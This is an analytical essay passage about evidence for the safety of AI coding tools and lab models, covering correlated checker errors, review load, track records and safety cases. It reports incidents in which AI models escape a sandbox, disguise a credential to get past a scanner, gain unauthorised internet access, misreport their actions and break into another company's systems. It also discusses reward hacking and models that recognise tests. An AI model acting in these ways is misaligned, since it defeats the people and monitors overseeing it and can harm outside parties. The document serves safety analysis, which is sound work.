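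A model can therefore improve its score by writing lines that look right to the checker. The study has no results on whether the functions compile, pass tests or meet their requirements, so the comparison cannot show which code is better.

Nine AUMOVIO developers then used the assistant on their own projects for two weeks and answered a survey. On average they rated the experience 3.89 out of 5. Four used the assistant daily and four rarely. One said that its code always followed the rules, and five said that it did most of the time. Six of the eight who answered preferred the prompted models to the specially trained ones. The prompted models were also faster. Those on a commercial service took about 15 to 29 seconds per answer, while the specially trained models took 85 to 94.

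The researchers call verification the most-used tool, with four mentions against three each for generating and editing. They also say that only large gaps are meaningful with nine respondents, and a lead of one mention is too small by that standard.

The pilot provides almost no evidence as an operational track record, although it was not designed to be one. Nobody logged how many functions the developers accepted, how much they changed them first, or which errors were found later. Even perfect logs would not have helped much in two weeks. If the four daily users had each accepted ten functions on each of ten working days, and none of those 400 functions had contained an error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 3.0/400, or 0.75% per function. The pilot does suggest that engineers will use a separate checker, even on human-written code, and a company could use the pilot to plan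 a longer trial with proper logs.

The researchers also warn that a generator and a checker from the same model family may miss the same defect. Their own checkers avoid this problem because they contain no language model, but it is harder to avoid when a team uses one AI tool to review another.

### When two checks miss the same error

Suppose two reviewers each miss 10% of dangerous errors. If their misses are independent, the second reviewer catches 90% of what the first overlooked, and only 1% get past both. If they always miss the same errors, the second reviewer adds nothing and 10% get past. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when two supposedly separate safeguards fail together for the same reason.

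This can happen even if the reviewers never influence each other. Suppose 90% of the errors are easy and each reviewer misses 2% of them, while 10% are hard and each reviewer misses 82% of those. Each reviewer then misses 0.9 × 2% + 0.1 × 82% = 10% overall. But both miss 0.9 × 0.02² + 0.1 × 0.82² = 6.8% of the errors, nearly seven times the 1% we get by multiplying their overall miss rates.

If ρ is the correlation between the two reviewers' misses, the share that both miss is 0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9.

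| Correlation | Errors both reviewers miss | Left over from 1,000 dangerous errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 10 |
| 0.1 | 1.9% | 19 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 37 |
| 0.6 | 6.4% | 64 |
| 1 | 10% | 100 |

Safety engineers first met this problem with human programmers. Some systems run several separately written versions of a program and take the majority result, on the assumption that the versions will rarely fail together. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Twenty-seven students at two American universities each wrote a program to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the task with each other. Each program had to pass 200 random tests before Knight and Leveson ran it on a million more and compared its results with those of a reference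 program.

Six of the programs never failed, and even the worst gave correct results in 99% of the tests. The worst program had about a 14% chance of passing 200 random tests despite its faults. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 of the million tests, compared with the roughly 126 their individual failure rates would predict if failures were independent. In two tests, eight programs failed at once.

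About half of the faults involved more than one program, and the common faults that Knight and Leveson examined occurred at both universities. For example, some students checking whether three points lie on a straight line remembered only one of the two angles, 0 and 180 degrees, that indicate this. Knight and Leveson suspect that some parts of a problem are harder and lead different people to the same mistake. They do not blame the specification, which an earlier experiment had helped to correct. They conclude that several versions may still help, but less than the independence calculation predicts.

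Advocates of the method disputed the experiment, and Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that some of them had misrepresented it. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent at the very high reliability aircraft need, because joint failures would be so rare that nobody could run enough tests to count them.

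### Do different language models make different mistakes?

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the 1986 experiment with AI. The study combined five coding agents, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. In the million further tests, 27 programs never failed. At least two programs failed together in 429 tests, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. In 158 pairs of programs from different agents, both programs failed at least once, and in 87 of those pairs they failed on exactly the same inputs. Many programs had to find the smallest circle around three points but instead calculated the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger.

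Taking the majority result of three programs reduced the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Ron and colleagues see this as strong evidence for the method, but a single program with 10,469 failures accounts for more than half of the original average, and voting easily removes one outlier. Voting does not remove faults that the programs share, and almost a third of the groups of three still failed, up to 419 times. None of the accepted programs from OpenAI's Codex failed, so choosing Codex would have helped more than voting, if anyone had known beforehand that it was the best agent.

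Nogueira and colleagues studied many small problems instead of one larger one, using twelve mostly older or smaller models. For 65.9% of the pairs of programs, joint failures were significantly more frequent than they would be if the programs failed independently. The share rose to 71.8% for boundary cases, such as the largest permitted value, where a missing range check matters. A vote among five programs raised the share of fully correct results from 88% to 91%. This was 44% of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently, and only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the style of the prompt made almost no difference, so telling the same model to act as a second, more critical programmer probably adds little independence.

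An AI reviewer, by contrast, judges an answer that another model has already given. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined over 350 models on multiple-choice questions and a task of rating job applicants. On one set of questions with three wrong options each, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, against 33% by chance. When one model graded another, it marked shared mistakes as correct and so overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own provider. For code, this would mean that a reviewer approves a wrong limit because it would have written the same one.

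Studies of other subjects also find shared errors, though to very different degrees:

- **Law:** in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed a question picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model at 90.5%.
- **Forecasting:** *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters.
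- **Calculation:** in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), the results of the most similar pair of models had a correlation of 0.65, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was mostly between 0.38 and 0.54 with the others.

Some of this agreement comes from questions with one tempting wrong answer, not from the two models being similar. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) allows for this by comparing how often each pair agrees on a wrong answer with how often the remaining models do.

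It is unclear whether better models will make more independent errors. Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models shared more of their errors, even across companies. Nogueira and colleagues found that stronger models failed in more distinctive ways, although several programs from one strong model still failed together. The first study measured wrong options and the second measured failed tests, so both results may be right. A team cannot tell from either study how its own two tools will behave.

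A team can test whether two reviewers miss errors independently by planting errors. Suppose the first reviewer misses 10 of 100 planted errors and the second misses one of those ten. This looks like independence, but with only ten cases, the second reviewer's true miss rate on such errors could be as high as 39% at 95% confidence. On that figure, roughly 4% of errors would get past both reviewers, not 1%. Independence is easier to argue for when the checks work in different ways, such as a static analyser and an engineer, although both will still miss an error in a requirement they share.

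### How much human reviewers can carry

If the company with 600 AI-written changes a month spends half an hour reviewing each, it needs 300 hours a month, or about two engineers reviewing full time. If the number of changes doubles and the company hires nobody, those engineers have 15 minutes for each change. Companies may respond by reviewing less, as the firm in He and colleagues' study did.

Automation bias can make matters worse, since one accepted mistake can cause others. *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI* (2026) describes how an AI tool might link a small change to the wrong problem report. If the programmer accepts the link without checking it, later tools will summarise the change wrongly and choose reviewers with the wrong expertise.

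Some evidence on code review is encouraging. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 participants as they reviewed code with or without a label saying that a language model wrote it. The label did not make them less thorough, and they took longer when they saw it. But participants in an experiment know they are being watched, and they have not just approved 500 correct changes in a row. The result is therefore evidence against assuming that reviewers are careless from the start, but their attention could still decline over months.

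Giving reviewers an AI assistant does not necessarily help either. In a controlled study cited by Yang and colleagues, expert developers who received AI-written reviews found additional minor problems but no additional serious ones, and they saved no time. In Yang and colleagues' own tests, AI reviewers relied on misleading descriptions of a change. The best one ran code in fewer than 10% of its steps and otherwise mostly read and searched. An AI coding tool's description of its own change could therefore mislead both the AI reviewer and the engineer. AI reviewers can also add work. In *LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025), models that reviewed written safety arguments sometimes invented problems or made remarks too general to be useful.

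### The competence shadow

In hazard analysis, engineers list what could go wrong with a product. Siddique (2026), in *The Competence Shadow*, is concerned that an AI-written list narrows what people consider. For the brake controller, the AI might list a pedal sensor that sends nothing and one that sends a noisy signal. An engineer who checks both entries carefully may never think of a sensor that sends 130.

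In his model, Siddique assumes that using an AI reduces an engineer's ability to find further hazards in four ways. The AI's list defines what counts as a hazard, so the engineer can still think of only 80% of the possibilities. Checking the listed entries leaves only 30% of the time for finding new ones. Engineers doubt ideas of their own that are not on the AI's list, and keep only 70% of them. Managers see how fast the AI works and cut the time for the analysis to 60%. Multiplying these factors leaves the engineer with 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.6, or about 10%, of their normal ability.

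Suppose the engineer alone would find 85% of all hazards and the AI finds 65%. If the engineer starts from the AI's list, they find only 0.10 × 85% = 8.5% of the remaining 35%. Together they find 65% + 35% × 8.5% = 68%, which is less than the engineer would find alone. If the engineer makes a list first and the AI only adds to it, the model gives 90%.

These figures are theoretical, since Siddique chose the values behind them for illustration and states that nobody has measured them in safety engineering. The model also treats the four effects as separate, although an engineer with less time may check the AI's entries less carefully. The paper gives 74% as the share of hazards the AI would have to find before the first arrangement stopped doing harm, but his formula gives about 84%.

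A third arrangement, in which people and AI work separately and then combine their lists, reaches 88% in the model. That calculation uses three human analysts, while the 68% figure uses one. The three analysts would still reach 88% without the AI, so the increase comes from the extra people.

The measurements Siddique cites support parts of the idea. In a field experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues with 758 consultants, AI help lowered performance by 19 percentage points on tasks beyond the AI's ability. But consultants are not safety engineers, and the experiment did not separate the four effects. Even without better data, reviewers can write down which checks they expect in a sensor function before they open the AI's version. Someone who has written "value out of range" on a list will probably notice if that check is missing.

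### A record of the whole workflow

Siddique argues that safety teams should qualify the workflow instead of the tool. For a track record, this means collecting evidence about the generator and its checks together. This record is easier to specify because the requirements apply to the functions the team releases, not to everything the tool might do.

The team can also divide a demanding claim into two easier ones. The rate of escaped errors is the rate at which the generator makes dangerous errors, multiplied by the share that all the checks together miss. Suppose the checks catch three dangerous errors in 1,000 changes. At 95% confidence, the generator makes such errors in fewer than 0.8% of changes. If the checks also catch all of 300 planted errors, that supports a combined miss rate below 1%. The product of the two bounds is 8 × 10⁻⁵, which meets the target of one in 10,000 after less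 than two months instead of 50.

This approach gives somewhat lower confidence, at least 90% instead of 95%, and relies on the important assumption that the checks catch the generator's real errors as reliably as the planted ones. Few teams will have checks that miss fewer than 1% of dangerous errors. Teams also need to measure the combined miss rate directly, because multiplying the miss rates of separate checks would again assume independence.

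A change of model also invalidates less of the record, because the static analyser, the tests and the reviewers stay the same and most of the evidence about them still applies. If the old model made dangerous errors in 0.5% of changes, the checks would catch about three a month. If the new model makes them in 5%, the checks will catch about 30, and the team will notice within weeks. The team would take far longer to notice the difference from escaped errors alone, because they are so rare.

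A new model can also make fewer errors overall, but ones that are harder to find. Suppose the error rate falls from 0.5% to 0.2%, but the checks now miss 20% of errors instead of 1%. The team will catch about one error a month instead of three, which looks like progress, but the rate of escaped errors will have risen from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to 4 × 10⁻⁴. After every model change, the team therefore has to remeasure the share of errors the checks miss, using errors typical of the new model. If an AI reviewer in the workflow runs on the new model, its part of the record has to start again too.

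## Track records inside AI laboratories

AI laboratories use their own models as tools to develop new ones. A model may write training code, prepare tests or review training data for its successor. Errors in this work can become part of the new model, just as a code generator's error can become part of a car's brake software.

In reinforcement learning (RL), for example, a model attempts tasks, a program called a grader scores each attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Suppose an AI coding tool writes a grader that gives full marks when no test in a software project fails, but does not check whether any tests have been deleted. A model that deletes the failing tests gets full marks, so it learns to delete tests, and every copy of the finished model will have this habit. If an AI evaluation tool approves the grader, the error stays in place.

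Developers call this kind of exploitation reward hacking. *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, in The Indian Express, reports that OpenAI suggests having both AI agents and people check the training data to reduce reward hacking. Agents that do these checks are doing safety-relevant work. A laboratory that cuts back the human checks because the agents have done well so far is relying on an operational track record.

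An AI model can also become a tool for building the next one. If the model that learned to delete tests later writes graders, it may leave the same gap in them, and its successor will learn to delete tests too. Errors in brake software cannot spread this way because brake software never writes the next code generator.

### Volume of use

Anthropic reports the share of its merged code that Claude writes, and its R&D Automation Index tracks how far Claude has taken over research work. These figures measure how much a laboratory depends on its model, not how many errors the model makes. If a model writes 8,000 of a laboratory's 10,000 monthly changes, its share is 80% whether it leaves one or 80 hazardous errors in the code each month. A merged change is one that a person or a program accepted, and the studies of open-source projects found defects in merged code too.

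Usage volume counts as a number of trials only if someone checks the results. Suppose the laboratory's engineers can examine 2,000 of the 8,000 changes thoroughly. If they choose them at random and find no hazardous error, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.15% of all 8,000 changes contain an error they would have recognised. If they examine only the changes that look suspicious, they may find more errors, but they cannot estimate the error rate among the rest. In either case, the 6,000 unchecked changes add nothing to the record, although they may account for most of the usage figure.

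### Research results that others can check

Some research done by AI needs hardly any track record behind it, because people can check the result directly. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that could work on its own for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. Mathematicians can check a disproof without knowing how reliable its author is.

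The same model also took part in the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. It found a better schedule for reducing the learning rate, which determines how much each training step changes the small model. Other participants adopted the method, and six successive record submissions, from 3,030 steps down to 2,890, cite it. Anyone can check the results by running the training and counting the steps.

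Safety research often has no such score. Suppose an AI agent builds a new test for deception, and a model passes it. The model may be honest, or the test may be unable to detect deception. Researchers can try the test on models they have deliberately trained to deceive, but this only shows whether it detects the kinds of deception they thought of. For other kinds, they still have to rely on the agent's judgement, and its record there is hard to establish because nobody has a list of the right answers.

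A tool can produce a correct result and still behave improperly. OpenAI had told its model to post its contest results only in Slack, the company's messaging service. The model instead followed the contest's instructions, which asked participants to submit their work on the public site GitHub.

### A pause after incidents in internal use

The model could reach GitHub only by leaving its sandbox, a closed environment meant to block outside access. It searched for about an hour, found a vulnerability and published its result. In another task, it tried to obtain other systems' private solutions. When a scanner blocked the login credential it was using, the model disguised the credential and continued. It wrote, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner.

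OpenAI's existing tests had missed these failures. The company noticed them during limited, monitored use by its own staff and paused internal access. It then turned the incidents into new tests and trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it, and gave users a better view of what the model was doing. When OpenAI published its account on 20 July 2026, limited access had been back for several weeks, and the company had not seen another serious circumvention in that time.

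This is good evidence that use can reveal errors that tests miss. OpenAI had designed its tests for models that worked for shorter periods, and the tests gave this model too little opportunity to fail. However, OpenAI was monitoring the sessions closely. If it hadn't been, the same weeks of use might have been recorded as successful.

The sandbox had also gone months without an escape, but this turned out to be weak evidence of its security. Earlier models had usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction, so the record only showed that the sandbox could contain models that gave up easily. A safeguard's operational profile depends on what it has to withstand, so a more persistent model changes that profile even if the safeguard stays the same.

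OpenAI also points out that many safety controls approve or block single actions, but a series of acceptable actions can lead to an unacceptable outcome. This affects what a track record should count. If a model completes 200 sessions of 50 actions each without trouble, the 10,000 clean actions seem to support an error rate below 0.03% at 95% confidence. But the failure that matters is a whole session going wrong, and 200 clean sessions support only a failure rate below 1.5%.

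After the pause, OpenAI had to rebuild the track record almost from the beginning because it had retrained the model and changed the safeguards around it. It tested the new setup by replaying a small set of situations in which the model had previously misbehaved. The safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. It does not give the numbers needed to calculate a detection rate. The model also did not always attempt the same action again, partly because of random variation, so a replay without misbehavior does not necessarily show that the safeguards worked.

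In one case OpenAI rated as low severity, the model issued a command to stop every process it had permission to stop. The command timed out and did no damage. But a missing range check in brake software counts as a hazardous error even if no sensor has failed yet, and by the same reasoning, this command's severity rating should reflect what it would have done had it succeeded. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the newsletter writer thezvi makes a related demand that laboratories treat an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard prevents it or the model abandons it for strategic reasons.

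### More interruptions

OpenAI stopped work again in August, when it paused RL training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned training run on hold while it tested safeguards at a smaller scale. On 20 September, a model in training exploited a faulty configuration of DNS, the system that translates internet names into addresses, and gained limited internet access. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news article on OpenAI's later account, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

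About a week after that incident, and less than a month after GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Wall Street Journal, in an interview quoted by thezvi, that the new version was less honest than its predecessor about which actions it had taken and more often acted without the user's permission. A team that had assumed the older model's good record also applied to the new one, because the version number had barely changed, would have been wrong about both of these safety-relevant behaviours.

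Internal testing found this problem before the public could use the model, whereas with the long-running model, use revealed what the tests had missed. Laboratories therefore have good reason to keep both sources of evidence, even when one has recently done better.

Collecting a model's track record is less dangerous if the lab can stop the model quickly. IT之家 reports that OpenAI can now halt further output from its research systems within 35 seconds of a stop command. A car maker has no comparable control over brake software in cars on the road. But a quick stop limits only the harm that someone notices in time, and it cannot undo the effects of faulty code already used to train a model.

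### Which claims rest on use

Laboratories have begun to put such evidence into safety cases. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The British nuclear industry adopted safety cases in 1965, after the Windscale fire of 1957. Habli and colleagues acknowledge that critics see little robust evidence that safety cases work as a form of regulation. They also warn that safety cases can turn into paperwork, as a review found after the loss of a British military aircraft in 2006.

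In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to document safety in a structured way before they continue any frontier RL training run. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that it is difficult to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The paper offers guidelines for such a case, but only for RL training, not for internal or external deployment.

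Most of the evidence in these guidelines comes from tests and monitoring. OpenAI recommends alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and stress tests for the worst cases. It also recommends that teams attack their own sandboxes using models from current training runs. During training, a live monitor should detect unwanted actions, alert someone on call and pause the run automatically. Developers also analyse earlier runs and investigate incidents to improve the next run, but OpenAI does not propose that a long period without incidents should be enough to justify the next run.

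One claim in a later assessment does rest on use. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI signed agreements with the outside organisations Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Apollo will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions, which Apollo calls subversion. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the four claims that Apollo will assess. The table pairs each claim with the evidence it mainly depends on.

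| Claim | Main kind of evidence |
|---|---|
| Training did not encourage subversion | Training data and records of the training process |
| Demanding tests and attacks do not bring out subversion | Tests |
| Models have not attempted subversion during internal use | Record of use |
| The reasoning behind subversion would be detectable | Tests of the monitoring |

The third claim is only as strong as the fourth, because a record without flagged attempts gives no upper bound on how much subversion could have occurred without leaving a trace in a model's reasoning or actions.

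Apollo plans to put six people inside OpenAI for four months and publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how a removal weakens its conclusions. It can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September, after Anthropic made the same pledge.

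OpenAI mostly reviews its own decisions. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, 2026) says that a model needs a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. The committee is more independent than the team that built the model, but it is still part of the same organisation.

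Laboratories also write their own system cards, the safety reports they publish with new models. David Robinson, who led this work at OpenAI, resigned in October 2026 and said that AI companies were not being nearly careful enough. In *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, thezvi takes his resignation as a sign of deep cultural problems. The resignation does not show that any particular figure in the cards is wrong. Robinson wrote the card for GPT-6 Astra, which thezvi considers full of warnings, so a laboratory's own report can contain plenty of bad news. But an outsider cannot tell from the card alone what the laboratory left out.

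### Models that recognise tests

Calculations from past successes depend on future cases resembling past ones. A compiler translates a file the same way for an assessor as for a programmer, but a language model may detect signs of testing, an ability called evaluation awareness, and may then behave differently.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the sessions it treats as real and never misbehaves when it recognises a test. If it recognises 90% of the tests, it will misbehave in only 0.1% of all tests. In 3,000 tests, the developers will see about three failures instead of 30. More tests of the same kind will only make the misleading 0.1% figure more precise. If the model recognises every test, 3,000 clean results will seem to support a rate below 0.1%, even though the real rate is 1%.

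Apollo Research and OpenAI measured evaluation awareness during an experimental training run and found that it rose from 2% to 20.6%. This suggests that training can increase evaluation awareness unintentionally. If the final figure meant that the model recognised about one test in five, and it behaved perfectly in those tests, a real failure rate of 1% would appear as about 0.8%, which is a small distortion. But this kind of measurement can count only recognition that leaves a visible sign. The rise also does not show that the model behaved differently when it recognised a test, or how often released models do so.

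OpenAI's guidelines recommend that developers track how often a model recognises that it is being tested and set limits beyond which work must stop. They also advise against showing automated graders a model's step-by-step reasoning, because a model rewarded for harmless-looking reasoning may learn to hide the rest. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes how the company combines fixed tests with monitoring during training and deployment, simulated deployment, and audits designed to find weaknesses.

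Evaluation awareness makes records from real work more valuable, since those sessions are not tests. If the model mistakes some of them for tests and behaves better as a result, it will probably do the same in similar sessions later, so the observed rate of misbehaviour is still a useful predictor. This holds only while conditions, including monitoring, stay the same. If a laboratory removes its monitors after a year of good behaviour, the record may not predict how the model behaves without them.

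Many errors do not depend on whether the model expects to be monitored. For example, OpenAI's models had become worse at remembering instructions during long sessions. Suppose a laboratory has monitored 30,000 varied sessions and found no case in which the model forgot a safety-relevant instruction. If the monitor detects half of such cases, the formula from earlier gives an upper bound of 3.0/(30,000 × 0.5), or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per session. This is useful evidence about forgetting if the sessions are reasonably independent. It is little evidence about a model that hides what it is doing, because the 50% detection rate came from errors that the model had no reason to hide.

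Even deliberate circumvention may be visible, as when OpenAI's model explained why it was disguising the credential. OpenAI uses the term "monitorability" for how easily monitors can recognise such behaviour, and measures it during training and before deployment. The company needs to repeat the measurement for each new model, because a successor might leave its intentions out of its reasoning, which would make the same monitor much less effective.

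### Laboratory practice and the standards' conditions

No functional safety standard requires a laboratory to qualify the models it uses for its own development work. ISO 26262's conditions for a record of use are still a reasonable way to judge how much such a record can support. The table applies them to OpenAI's internal use, as the company describes it.

| Condition | Laboratory practice |
|---|---|
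| Same purpose and comparable use cases | Staff use the models for many kinds of practical work, so a record needs sorting by task |
| Comparable environment and constraints | The company controls the environment, but models gain wider access as they move from research to internal use |
| Sufficient data | Easy to collect, if the laboratory counts whole sessions that someone has checked |
| Unchanged specification | Rules and safeguards change after incidents |
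| Systematic recording of malfunctions | Monitoring covers all internal deployments in which models use tools, but its detection rate is uncertain |
| Valid only for the considered version | Retraining and new models keep interrupting the record |

Laboratories have an advantage over ordinary customers in the second and fifth conditions because they control the servers, instructions and permissions. They can also inspect complete sessions, whereas few companies keep such thorough records of how their engineers use a compiler. OpenAI recommends storing transcripts of training runs so that nobody, including an AI agent, can alter them later.

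Stating the purpose and environment is harder. Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, explains that safety engineers normally assess a system for its intended use under specified conditions, and decide what belongs to the system and what belongs to its surroundings. A model that looks for ways out of its sandbox makes that boundary uncertain. Habli and colleagues add that safety cases for frontier models tend to examine what a model can do separately from any particular place of use. A record of use always comes from a particular place, so a laboratory can use it to support a claim about reviewing graders in its own research system, but hardly a claim about everything the model can do.

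The laws that do apply to laboratories concern severe risks more than the quality of development tools. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows California's law on frontier AI and the EU AI Act. Its risk assessment covers released models, but it covers internal models only in some cases, for risks that arise when a model gets around human oversight. An AI tool that unintentionally writes a faulty grader would probably not count as such a risk, although the error could affect every copy of the next model.

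The reporting rules also do not produce a complete public list of malfunctions. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* notes that Californian officials said the break-in did not reach the state's threshold for mandatory reporting. OpenAI did notify the EU authorities, but the EU's rules do not require an independent investigation. GovAI adds that the public has learned of recent incidents only through independent research and disclosures by AI companies, victims and government evaluators.

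Three US federal agencies have since issued ten practices for handling incidents during AI training and evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, they include watching for unexpected activity, confirming containment before agents resume work and notifying the government. The practices are voluntary, so two laboratories with equally reliable models could publish very different numbers of incidents. A car supplier that wants to cite a laboratory's internal record as evidence for its own AI coding tool would need the underlying logs and the monitor's measured detection rate, since a laboratory could also publish few incidents because it looks less carefully.
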